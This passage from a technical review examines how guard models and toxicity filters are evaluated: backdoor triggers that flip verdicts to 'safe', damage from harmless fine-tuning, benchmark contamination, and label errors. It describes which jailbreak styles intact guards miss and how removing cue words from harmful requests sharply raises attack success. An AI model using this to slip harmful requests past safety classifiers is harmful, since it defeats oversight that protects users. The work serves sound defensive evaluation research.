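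Much of that fifth comes from a single phrase that happened to begin with the same letters as the trigger's first word. With the two stronger Llama backdoors, this phrase alone had an FNR of 85% to 90%. The average therefore makes the weakness look mild and general, when it comes mostly from one phrase's accidental resemblance to the trigger. For this reason, a handful of random phrases is too few, and a paper should show the full distribution of their results, as ToxScreen does with its thousands of candidates.

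How far a backdoor spreads to related text also differs between base models. On Qwen, the effect appeared with one distinctive word from Lelle's trigger, while on Llama it appeared with a much more common one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a trigger on chat models, a single fragment set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. They found that another model family needed more of the trigger, and they saw no clear pattern with model size.

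ToxScreen also reports a "false trigger rate", the share of prompts with no addition on which the model shows the planted behaviour. This is not the missing control, because the 4B classifier would score about 1% by that measure even though almost any added string changes its label.

### Which results apply to classification

According to the ToxScreen abstract, the backdoors generalise to harmful inputs that the models hadn't seen. There is less evidence of this for classifiers than the abstract suggests, because most of the tests on other harmful-query sets were run on models trained to answer harmful requests.

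| Test | Backdoors that suppress refusals | Backdoored classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Yes | Yes |
| AdvBench and BeaverTails | Yes | No results given |
| StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench | Yes | No results given |
| Search through candidate strings | Yes | Yes |

The blog post confirms this reading, since its chart for unseen sets averages results across models trained to stop refusing, with two kinds of trigger. In the post, Hughes and colleagues also mention that a trigger learned on code made a classifier label other material as safe too. This would be relevant here, but they give no figures.

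The classifiers were trained on BeaverTails and tested on HarmBench, which has a different origin and style. The paper still calls HarmBench "in-distribution" and distinguishes it from the three unseen collections, which played no part in choosing models. This may mean that the HarmBench items were used to choose models. If so, the highest rate for each base model is slightly inflated, because picking the strongest backdoor on a set of items partly means picking the one that best suits those particular items. The inflation can hardly matter where rates are near 100%, but it could be a few points for the 12B model.

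One proposed remedy for the problem of random strings is also untested on classifiers. Hughes and colleagues developed a measure of how strongly an input is coupled to the weights behind a behaviour, and report that it separates most planted triggers from other strings that happen to work. According to the blog post, combining this measure with a readout of the model's tendency to refuse recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while two methods that optimise a prompt never did. But the paper defines the measure for refusal, sentiment and attitudes to a named person, and a one-word safety label may not have an equivalent internal signal.

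Hughes and colleagues say they are releasing all the models and their evaluation code, so other researchers could fill the gap in the table. Each classifier would need to give only 900 one-word answers, labelling the 300 prompts in the three unseen sets once with the trigger, once with random text and once with nothing added.

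## Guard models damaged by harmless fine-tuning

A guard model can get worse without anyone attacking it. Companies often fine-tune downloaded models, and even harmless training data can make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a Llama 2 chat model that lost some of its safety training after fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that guard models can be even more fragile, with one going from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. If that is right, a falling benchmark score is weak evidence of an attack. However, a guard model's job is to label prompts, and it isn't clear that a refusal rate measures how well it does that.

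### Three guard models and 2,000 instructions

Hossain and colleagues tested IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and WildGuard (7 billion). They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that also supplied ToxScreen's harmless requests. Training took three passes through the data, or about 190 updates per model.

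They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, harmful compliance and "ambiguous" outputs that were neither. Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none, and all 20 of its outputs became ambiguous. WildGuard fell from 7 refusals to 1, while Llama Guard 3 rose from 1 to 3.

Each of the 20 prompts is worth 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for Granite Guardian's two rates are about 64% to 95% and 0% to 16%, so sampling error can't explain its fall. WildGuard's intervals, 18% to 57% and 1% to 24%, overlap. Hossain and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no keyword results for harmless prompts.

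They also repeated the training with a penalty for shifting the internal activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Granite Guardian then refused 15 of the 20. The examples and keywords were the same in both runs, so neither can by itself explain the fall to zero.

Using Alpaca makes the experiment less realistic. Hossain and colleagues have in mind a company that adapts a guard model to its own field, and developers do adapt guard models. NVIDIA, for example, fine-tuned Llama Guard to make *Aegis AI Content Safety LlamaGuard Defensive 1.0*, but it used a content-safety dataset and kept the "safe" or "unsafe" output. Alpaca consists of instructions with answers, so it trains a guard model to answer prompts rather than label them. Some loss of the labelling format is therefore expected.

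### Refusal keywords and safety labels

Refusal keywords are a reasonable, if crude, way to score a chat model, but a guard model that works properly doesn't refuse anything. According to Mozilla's documentation page *Llama Guard*, Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. *DARWIN* (2026), which compares several guard models, treats "yes" from a later version of Granite Guardian as a verdict of "unsafe". Such a verdict neither explicitly declines a request nor provides harmful content, so Hossain and colleagues could have counted a correct answer as ambiguous under their definitions. They don't list their keywords, so some verdicts may have matched one.

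The results for the original Llama Guard 3 suggest that most did not. Before any fine-tuning, it had a refusal rate of 5% and an ambiguous rate of 90%. Mozilla scored Llama Guard 3's labels, apparently using the 1-billion-parameter version, and reports an F1 of 0.8909 on JailbreakBench. If the test used all 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the model must have caught 98 harmful requests and flagged 22 harmless ones, because no other counts give that F1. If the smaller version's labels catch 98% of harmful requests, the larger version is unlikely to catch only 5% of similar ones.

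The fine-tuned WildGuard and the untouched Llama Guard 3 have the same keyword scores of 5% refusal, 5% compliance and 90% ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues interpret these scores as severe damage in WildGuard but as the normal starting point in Llama Guard 3.

WildGuard's starting rate of 35% is also hard to believe as a detection rate. A purpose-built classifier that caught only 7 of 20 openly harmful prompts would be nearly useless before any fine-tuning. Many of the other 13 outputs were probably verdicts whose wording the keywords didn't match. If so, the fall to 5% shows that WildGuard's wording changed, but its decisions may not have.

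A second test of WildGuard used prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% before fine-tuning to 17.1% after. These percentages are consistent with 36 and 67 successes out of 392 prompts, a rise too large to attribute to chance. Hossain and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, although they had classed most of its outputs as ambiguous.

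This rate isn't an FNR either. If the judge checks WildGuard's output for harmful content, it may not count a wrong verdict of "safe" as a success, because the verdict itself contains none. The increase may instead mean that WildGuard had started to answer some requests, as the Alpaca examples trained it to do. That would be a fault in a guard model, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts WildGuard would let through.

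### Counting unreadable outputs

Even a test that looks for the right labels needs a rule for outputs that contain none. Let c be the number of harmful prompts with a readable "unsafe" verdict, m the number with a readable "safe" verdict and u the number with no readable verdict. The FNR is then

(m + u) / (c + m + u) if unreadable outputs count as safe

m / (c + m + u) if they count as unsafe

m / (c + m) if the tester drops them as missing

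The next table applies these formulas to the 20-prompt test. To make the calculation possible, it counts refusals as catches, compliance as misses and ambiguous outputs as unreadable, so the percentages are not estimates of the models' true FNRs.

| Guard model | c, m, u | FNR, unreadable as safe | FNR, unreadable as unsafe | FNR, unreadable dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, original | 17, 0, 3 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
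| Granite Guardian, fine-tuned | 0, 0, 20 | 100% | 0% | Undefined |
| WildGuard, original | 7, 0, 13 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard, fine-tuned | 1, 1, 18 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, original | 1, 1, 18 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 3, 2, 15 | 85% | 10% | 40% |

After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's FNR is 100% if unreadable outputs count as safe and 0% if they count as unsafe. Llama Guard 3's FNR falls by 10 points under the first rule and rises by 5 under the second, so whether fine-tuning did harm depends on the rule.

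A deployed guard model's output should be interpreted the way the surrounding software interprets it. Mozilla's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 rejects a prompt if the output contains the word "unsafe" and accepts it otherwise. Behind this wrapper, a guard model that wrote only irrelevant text would pass every harmful prompt, and customers would notice nothing because no harmless prompt would be blocked. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" would also let the prompt through, although Hossain and colleagues would count it as a success for safety.

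Other software blocks content when it can't find a verdict. One function in NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit, documented in *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, returns "harmful" in that case. With this function, the collapsed guard model would have an FNR of 0% and an FPR of 100%. It would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of harmful queries, even though it would block all traffic in use.

OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to its guardrail software, covers the related case of a check that fails to run, for example because of an invalid model name. By default the request continues, but developers can turn on a stricter mode that raises an error. Unreadable output may not count as a failure to run, so the stricter mode might not catch it.

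Researchers also treat unclear outputs differently, and Lelle and the ToxScreen team made opposite choices. *SentGuard* (2026) gives its own guard model a third label, "uncertain", which counts as unsafe under a strict rule but not under a loose one. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) counts "potentially harmful" as harmful. Both labels are judgements about the content, and an operator may well want to block on them, whereas an unreadable output contains no judgement.

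Hossain and colleagues recommend treating a high rate of ambiguous outputs as a sign of collapse. The rate must be compared with the original model's, because undamaged guard models also produce odd outputs. *ThinkGuard* (2025) includes examples from BeaverTails in which Aegis Guard adds unrelated political text and Llama Guard 2 appends repeated, conflicting labels.

Some testers avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of the two possible verdict words, as *DARWIN* does for the guard model ShieldGemma. This produces a label even if the model would have written something else. Running the same comparison on the fine-tuned Granite Guardian would show whether the model could no longer recognise harm or had only stopped writing its verdict.

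### Evidence from inside the models

The measurements of internal activations are better suited to this question, since they don't depend on wording and they include harmless prompts. Hossain and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the end of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, with some repeats. One measure, the Fisher score, divides the distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups:

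Fisher score = ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖ / (σ_harmful + σ_harmless)

Another measure, CKA, compares how a model arranges the same prompts relative to each other before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means the arrangement is unchanged, and 0 means the two arrangements have no resemblance.

| Guard model | Fisher score before and after | Distance between averages before and after | CKA after |
|---|---|---|---|
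| Granite Guardian | 0.68, 0.00 | 12.19, 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 0.97, 1.01 | 11.03, 7.94 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.62, 0.47 | 12.34, 9.97 | 0.83 |

The figures suggest that Llama Guard 3 suffered moderate damage, which the keyword test missed entirely, and that WildGuard still separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before. Hossain and colleagues therefore attribute WildGuard's failure to the step that turns this distinction into an output. That fits the simpler explanation that fine-tuning on Alpaca disrupted the output format.

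If Granite Guardian's figures are correct, harmful and harmless prompts had become indistinguishable inside the model, so no way of reading its output could recover a useful verdict. But the zeros are suspicious. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is also 0.00, and about 190 small updates would have had to bring the averages of two sets of prompts from 12 units apart to agreement at two decimal places. A numerical failure during training or measurement could have turned every activation to zero, which would produce all four results. Such a failure could also explain why the model neither refused nor complied, when training on Alpaca would normally push it towards answering. Hossain and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A second training run with another random seed would be an easy check.

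They conclude that CKA and the Fisher score predict safety behaviour better than the size of the change in activations does. Three models are weak evidence for that. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly when its refusal rate fell, and Llama Guard 3's Fisher score fell when its refusal rate rose. The keywords may have caused this disagreement, but if so, they can't be used to measure the behaviour that the internal measures are meant to predict.

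### Studies that score the labels

Few studies of harmless fine-tuning test guard models. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) uses "guardrails" to mean chat models' own refusals rather than separate guard models. The studies that score a classifier's labels report mixed results.

The clearest total failure is an image guard model in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). After fine-tuning under a policy that permits every image, it became an "always-safe" classifier and scored an F1 of 0% under every other policy, meaning it caught no unsafe images. There was no attacker, and the training labels were correct for the policy. But every label was "safe", so the failure is less surprising than a collapse caused by fine-tuning on Alpaca.

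*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) appears more reassuring. Its researchers updated Llama Guard 3 on jailbreak prompts, one at a time, and then tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the 8-billion-parameter model's final F1 stayed between 77% and 81%, with a median of 80%. However, a classifier that flags everything would also score

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 80%

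if the F1 is for the unsafe class. The updates used only unsafe prompts, so a drift towards flagging everything is just what a tester should look for, and separate FNRs and FPRs would settle it.

General damage can also occur in a classifier that never changes. Some companies train a small classifier on a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, and later update the language model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such an update by adding noise to the embeddings of online comments. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from at least 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Its outputs remained readable, and its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

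The simulated updates were probably much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1 degree. But under their formula for random noise, 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions produces a noise vector with a length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may behave differently. The experiment illustrates this kind of failure but doesn't measure how often ordinary updates cause it.

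### General damage and backdoors

With labels for harmful and harmless items, the different kinds of damage leave different patterns. The figures below are invented.

| Classifier | FNR, plain | FNR, random text added | FNR, trigger added | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10% | 12% | 12% | 3% |
| Shifted towards "safe" | 45% | 47% | 47% | 0.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
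| Backdoored | 11% | 13% | 95% | 3% |

General damage shows in the first column, while the backdoored classifier looks normal there. The false positive rate (FPR) then helps identify the damage. An operator can often correct a shift in scores by moving the threshold, but this can't repair a classifier whose scores are random.

Real damage is rarely spread as evenly as in the table. Hossain and colleagues write that fine-tuning raised WildGuard's attack success rate in 14 of 22 harm categories, but their table shows increases in 11, no change in 9 and decreases in 2. Each category has only 10 or 16 prompts, and most of the changes amount to one or two of them, so a cluster of misses in one category is poor evidence that somebody targeted it.

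Severe damage can hide a backdoor. A classifier that already misses every plain harmful item can't miss more when the trigger is present, so comparing its misses with and without the trigger shows no difference, whether or not a backdoor exists. A classifier can easily have both problems. Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive a company's own fine-tuning, which might itself do general damage.

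Harmless data can also create backdoor-like behaviour. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a guard model on thousands of medical questions, all correctly labelled "safe". The model may learn to treat medical language as a sign of safety, so adding such language to a harmful request would work like a theme trigger. Comparison with a clean control can reveal this cause only if the control was trained on the same medical questions. If the control is the original downloaded model, the whole effect would look like poisoning.

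Error rates can't establish intent either. An attacker who relabels training data as "safe" and a company that trains under a very permissive policy could end up with identical classifiers. The size of the damage offers a partial clue if testers know how the classifier responds to honest mistakes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) measures this as a slope, the loss of F1 per unit of random label error:

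s = −dF1 / dη

where η is the share of training labels that are wrong. With a slope of 0.5, random errors in 1% of the labels should cost about half a point of F1. If the same number of wrong labels costs 20 points, random mistakes are an unlikely explanation, but a systematic mistake by honest annotators could still do it. Settling the question would require the training data and a record of who supplied it.

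## Intact classifiers on public and unseen prompts

A guard model that nobody has poisoned or fine-tuned can do much worse on new prompts than on published ones. Of the guard models Young tested, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on prompts from public datasets, 91.0%, but it labelled 33.8% of the newly written prompts correctly. If public scores partly reflect familiar wording, the clean control in a poisoning experiment may look better than it would on other requests. The size of the drop in accuracy depends a good deal on how it is calculated, though.

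### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

The ten models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Nine come from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, and the tenth is a community version of Llama Guard. The 1,300 public prompts include JailbreakBench requests, real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, and ordinary conversation. Young wrote 145 new prompts, many in professional language, including 47 framed as research and 28 framed as corporate work.

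All nine guards in the published comparison lost accuracy on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. But a larger share of the new prompts are harmful (135 of 145, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public prompts, by Young's totals). A guard that labels everything safe would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of about 32 points that is unrelated to familiarity with the public prompts.

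Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts, so the two groups can be compared on harmful prompts alone. The last two columns below are calculated assuming that every guard classified the ten harmless new prompts correctly. Each mistake a guard made on those ten would raise its figure in the last column by 0.7 points.

| Guard model | Reported drop in accuracy, in points | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
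|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 | 85% | 37% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 49% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 83% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 34% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 59% | 47% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 51% | 46% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's drop nearly disappears. It missed most harmful prompts in both groups, and its accuracy was higher on the public group because that group contains many harmless prompts, which it almost always passes. Qwen3Guard's drop grows to 62 points, so the mix of prompts can't explain it.

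Familiarity with the public prompts might explain why the guards did worse on the new ones, but Young concedes that the results don't prove it, and that the new prompts may favour attack styles expected to succeed. The new prompts are also of a different kind from the public ones. Averaged over the guards, the error rate was 55% to 57% on the two public jailbreak collections and 9% to 28% on the blunt requests in the JailbreakBench categories. The jailbreaks had been public for years, so bluntness seems to help a typical guard classify a prompt more than prior publication does.

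Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. In one printed example, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, and another example asks what protects against social engineering. A chat model can't grant access to the database, and a guard could reasonably classify both prompts as safe. The annotators' close agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.89) shows only that they applied the same standard.

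The corporate prompts had the highest error rate, 96.8%. With nine guards each judging 28 prompts, that rate is consistent with 8 correct verdicts out of 252. Llama Guard 3 1B caught a quarter of the prompts, or 7, so the other eight guards together would have caught only one. Llama Guard 3 1B may not have recognized harm even in those 7, because it also wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts.

Young's recommendation of Granite Guardian 3.2 for its small drop is hard to justify. The model allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts but labelled only 49.9% correctly. The remaining 38% were presumably outputs without a usable verdict, and Young found that the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of cases. A guard that often gives no verdict on either group can have a small gap without generalising well.

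### Jailbreaks that an intact guard already misses

A guard's miss rate can vary more between jailbreak methods than between a clean and a poisoned model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that had already succeeded against one of three chat models. The table gives the share it caught. Template prompts place a request inside a prepared jailbreak text, and persuasion prompts rephrase the request to persuade the model to answer.

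| Chat model that answered the prompt | GCG suffix | Template | Persuasion | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 50.0% | 6.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 97.8% | 91.4% | 17.8% | 59.4% |

The test included only persuasion prompts that had succeeded, so the 17.8% can't be generalized to all persuasion prompts. The guard did worst on those that had worked on Meta's chat models. It is also built on a Meta model, so it may share their weaknesses. The results in the last column are harder to dismiss, because the guard missed 41% to 63% of requests that had no disguise.

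Zhao and colleagues proposed detecting harm from the chat model's internal activations instead, and their method caught 41.6% to 75.0% of the persuasion prompts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, retested this idea on 15 chat models with reworded prompts. In every model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies was better than the original method at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. They also tested a reading of the activations just before the reply, with the threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the chat model refused. It caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals themselves.

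Altered text can also make an intact guard look better. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares guards on Russian prompts and on versions with altered spelling, characters or style. The intact Llama Guard 4, the model that Huang and colleagues poisoned, had an FNR of 38% on the original prompts and 16% on the altered ones, but its FPR rose from 7% to 24%. It seems to have flagged strange text more readily, whether or not the request was harmful. Qwen3Guard's FNR rose from 8% to 15%.

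### Prompts that a guard may have seen in training

Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them, and this does happen with public safety prompts. *TAP* (2026), a paper on when a language model should answer, refuse or wait, trained on 509 of AdvBench's 520 requests, 256 from HarmBench and 90 of JailbreakBench's 100. It kept 144 other HarmBench requests for testing and found that only two had a near-duplicate in the training data. The paper cautions that learning HarmBench's general style may still have helped on the test requests.

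The overlap varies greatly between sets. The safety corpus in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) contained 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts but only 2 of AdvBench's 520, and the researchers removed the BeaverTails overlap before reporting results. In *ExpGuard* (2026), 18.6% of a new dataset closely resembled BeaverTails because both draw on the same older collection. Oblakov and colleagues found at least 21.3% of the prompts in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 test set in their own guard's training data, compared with 3.2% for ToxicChat. A general warning about contaminated benchmarks is therefore of little use without checking the particular model and set.

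A guard model can score higher on a benchmark after training on data from the same collection, even if it has seen none of the test items. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, used the training portions of several public collections to train a guard model to write out its reasoning. They then tested it on the test portions of three of these collections and on other sets. The table compares its F1 with that of Llama Guard 3 at the same size, 8 billion parameters.

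| Test set | Training portion used for GuardReasoner? | GuardReasoner | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 78.8% | 53.1% |
| Aegis | Yes | 90.2% | 71.4% |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 89.2% | 76.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| HarmBench | No | 91.9% | 98.9% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 99.5% | 99.5% |

GuardReasoner leads by 13 to 26 points on the three familiar collections and doesn't lead on any of the others. Part of this advantage is legitimate, because training on a collection also teaches the model the annotators' definition of harm. A company that defines harm differently wouldn't get that benefit.

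Exact memorisation is a narrower problem. The *Hubble* (2025) language models, trained on data with test items deliberately added, began to memorise items after a single copy but usually didn't improve on unseen items from the same test. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect can fade with further training, though it remained measurable for items repeated 144 times. Both papers study general language models. A guard model usually trains on safety prompts last, so it has little opportunity to forget them.

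Two other comparisons are weaker evidence about memorisation than they appear. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one public detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, and attributes the difference to memorisation. But the detector is designed to detect prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's plain requests contain none, so missing them all may be correct. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) selected 412 jailbreaks worded unlike WildGuard's training data and found that Llama Guard 3's score fell only from 96.4 to 94.8. Llama Guard 3 wasn't trained on that data, so the small drop is little evidence of what it had memorised.

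### Near-duplicates and cue words

AdvBench contains many near-duplicates besides the 24 bomb requests that Souly and colleagues counted. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity of every pair of requests on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-copy at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. AdvBench requests often begin with the same words, which raises their similarity scores, so the results at the stricter thresholds are more convincing. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85.

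Golchin and Wetter reduced AdvBench from 520 items to 207 by keeping one request from each group at a threshold of 0.9. If a classifier always gives the same verdict within a group, the full set carries no more information than 207 independent items. At an FNR of 10%, the 95% confidence interval then widens from 7.7%–12.9% to about 6.6%–14.8%. A random sample of 100 AdvBench items, a common size in these studies, would cover about 86 groups on average if the groups were equally large, and fewer otherwise.

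The repetition comes partly from cue words, which are words and phrases that make bad intent explicit. "Without getting caught" is among the most frequent three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests without such cues while keeping their purpose. Averaged over ten chat models, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. For HarmBench, the two rates were 10.55% and 79.10%.

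These figures are for harmful answers from chat models, so they don't give the FNR of any classifier. The rewriting also changed more than vocabulary, and GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in better datasets. Still, a modest judging error wouldn't explain a rise of almost 84 points.

There is some direct evidence that guards depend on cues too. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karne in which guard models were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to flag requests that chat models refuse as requests that chat models answer. Karne attributes both the refusals and the flags to explicit wording. That would also explain Llama Guard 3's poor results on the plain requests that chat models had answered.

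### When the label is wrong

Correcting labels can change classifiers' scores and ranking. Liu and colleagues sampled GuardReasoner's apparent errors and had three annotators relabel them. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner 8B's average F1 on the six prompt sets rose from 81.09% to 89.92%. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, gained 3.28 points, and Llama Guard 3 gained 0.90. On the OpenAI Moderation set, GuardReasoner went from 7.7 points behind Llama Guard 3 to 5.7 points ahead.

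This method of correcting labels favours GuardReasoner. The annotators reviewed only items where its verdict differed from the original label, so each label they changed to match its verdict turned one of its errors into a correct answer. The same change could turn another model's correct answer into an error. The annotators never checked items where GuardReasoner matched the original label, though some of those labels may also have been wrong. They also saw its verdicts and explanations, which may have influenced their decisions. A fairer check would cover every item where any model's verdict differed from the label, and would hide the models' verdicts from the annotators.

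The corrections still show that the original labels aren't reliable enough to distinguish between good classifiers. If even half of GuardReasoner's gain comes from fixing real labeling mistakes, those mistakes account for more than 4 points, which is larger than its original lead of about 3 points over the next-best model.

### The effect on a poisoning measurement

This hypothetical example assumes that an attacker gives Qwen3Guard a backdoor that turns 90% of its catches into misses, and that the trigger text doesn't affect the intact model. The starting rates below come from the calculation for Young's prompts, and the poisoned rates are invented.

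| Harmful prompts | FNR of the clean control | FNR of the poisoned classifier | Poisoning effect in points | Share of catches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 9% | 91% | 82 | 90% |
| New | 71% | 97% | 26 | 90% |

The backdoor is equally strong in both rows, but the poisoning effect is three times as large on the public prompts. If the control does well on the public prompts only because it has memorised them, the 82-point effect overstates how many extra misses the attack would cause on new requests. A tester who used only the new prompts might conclude that the backdoor was weak, when in fact the guard caught few of them even without it. Llama Guard 3 caught none of the persuasion prompts that had worked on Llama 2, so no backdoor could have caused more misses on them.

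The share of catches lost, used earlier for the toxicity filters, avoids this problem but is imprecise when the classifier catches few prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about 39 of the new harmful prompts. If a backdoor turned 35 of those into misses, the 95% confidence interval for the share lost would be about 76% to 96%.

Memorisation can also distort the measured effect of the trigger. In *Hubble*, training on paraphrases of a question didn't help a model answer the original wording. If what a guard memorises is similarly tied to exact wording, a trigger that rewrites the whole prompt will raise the FNR of both the clean and the poisoned classifier. Subtracting the clean control's triggered FNR removes most of this increase.

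Cue words in benchmark prompts can hide a weak backdoor. Suppose the guard's raw score for "unsafe" exceeds its score for "safe" by 6 on a blunt request and by 1 on a subtle one, and the trigger shifts the difference by 4 towards "safe". The guard still flags the blunt request but now passes the subtle one, so a benchmark of blunt requests such as AdvBench might show no effect. Real backdoors don't necessarily work this way. In the Llama Guard 4 experiments, the retraining attack let plain queries through more often than it let jailbreaks through.

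### The case for fixed public sets

Whoever writes new prompts chooses how difficult they are, and other researchers often can't check them. Young withheld the detailed templates to prevent misuse, and Oblakov and colleagues keep their test sets private. Anyone can inspect a public set and rerun the test on another classifier. Golchin and Wetter could find AdvBench's duplicates only because AdvBench is public. Once new prompts are published, however, they can end up in training data. JailbreakBench appeared in 2024, and two years later *TAP* trained on 90 of its requests.

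Using the same prompts doesn't guarantee comparable results. When Young gave ShieldGemma 2B the same prompts with seven instruction templates, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Oblakov and colleagues ran their guard on the same replies with two versions of their testing software and got F1 scores of 0.756 and 0.671.

For measuring poisoning, the best argument for a fixed set is that the clean control and the poisoned classifier can label the same items. If both start from the same base model, they share its contamination, and an item that is unusually hard or easy affects both. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guards, takes advantage of this by counting only the items on which two models differ:

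χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only the poisoned classifier misses, and c the number that only the control misses. Suppose that on 100 harmful items both models miss the same 12, the poisoned classifier misses 10 more and the control misses 2 others. Their FNRs are 22% and 14%. If each model had labelled a different set of 100 items, a difference this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Because they labelled the same items, χ² is 5.3 and that probability is about 2%, or 4% by an exact calculation.

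Pairing doesn't correct for duplicates, because the test still treats each item as independent evidence. If the 10 extra misses are all versions of one request, they are closer to one observation than to ten. Pairing also doesn't help when the intact classifier has a high FNR, because the items it already misses can't become new misses after an attack. Labeling errors cancel only partly, since harmless items mislabeled as harmful still shrink the measured effect when both classifiers pass them.

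## What the five cases share and how a sound test is built

All five cases measure a classifier with fixed sets of harmful items, but the conditions differ so much that few of the figures are directly comparable. The table's first column covers only the guard model from the first case, not the older toxicity filters.

| | Tong and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Young |
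|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Small guard model | Llama Guard 4 | Chat models on six base models | Three guard models | Ten guard models |
| Change to the classifier | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor | Harmless fine-tuning | None |
| Harmful items | Set and size not given | 100 from AdvBench | 159 from HarmBench | 20, and a larger set for WildGuard | 800 public, 135 new |
| Jailbreak variants | None | 150 each from PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo | None | None | Public jailbreaks |
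| Clean control | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly in a chart | The original model | Not needed |
| Harmful items without the trigger | Only within overall accuracy | Control only | Yes | All items | All items |
| Harmless items | Only within overall accuracy | None for the backdoors | None | Only for internal activations | 510 |
| Scorer | Not described | The classifier's label | Exact match with "safe" | Refusal keywords, and a guard model as judge | The classifier's label |
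| Repeated training | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | No training |

None of the three backdoor studies reports how often its backdoored classifier flags harmless items that contain the trigger. The table also has no case in which researchers describe retraining the same classifier with a new random seed.

### Which figures can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial, where it would make no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part.

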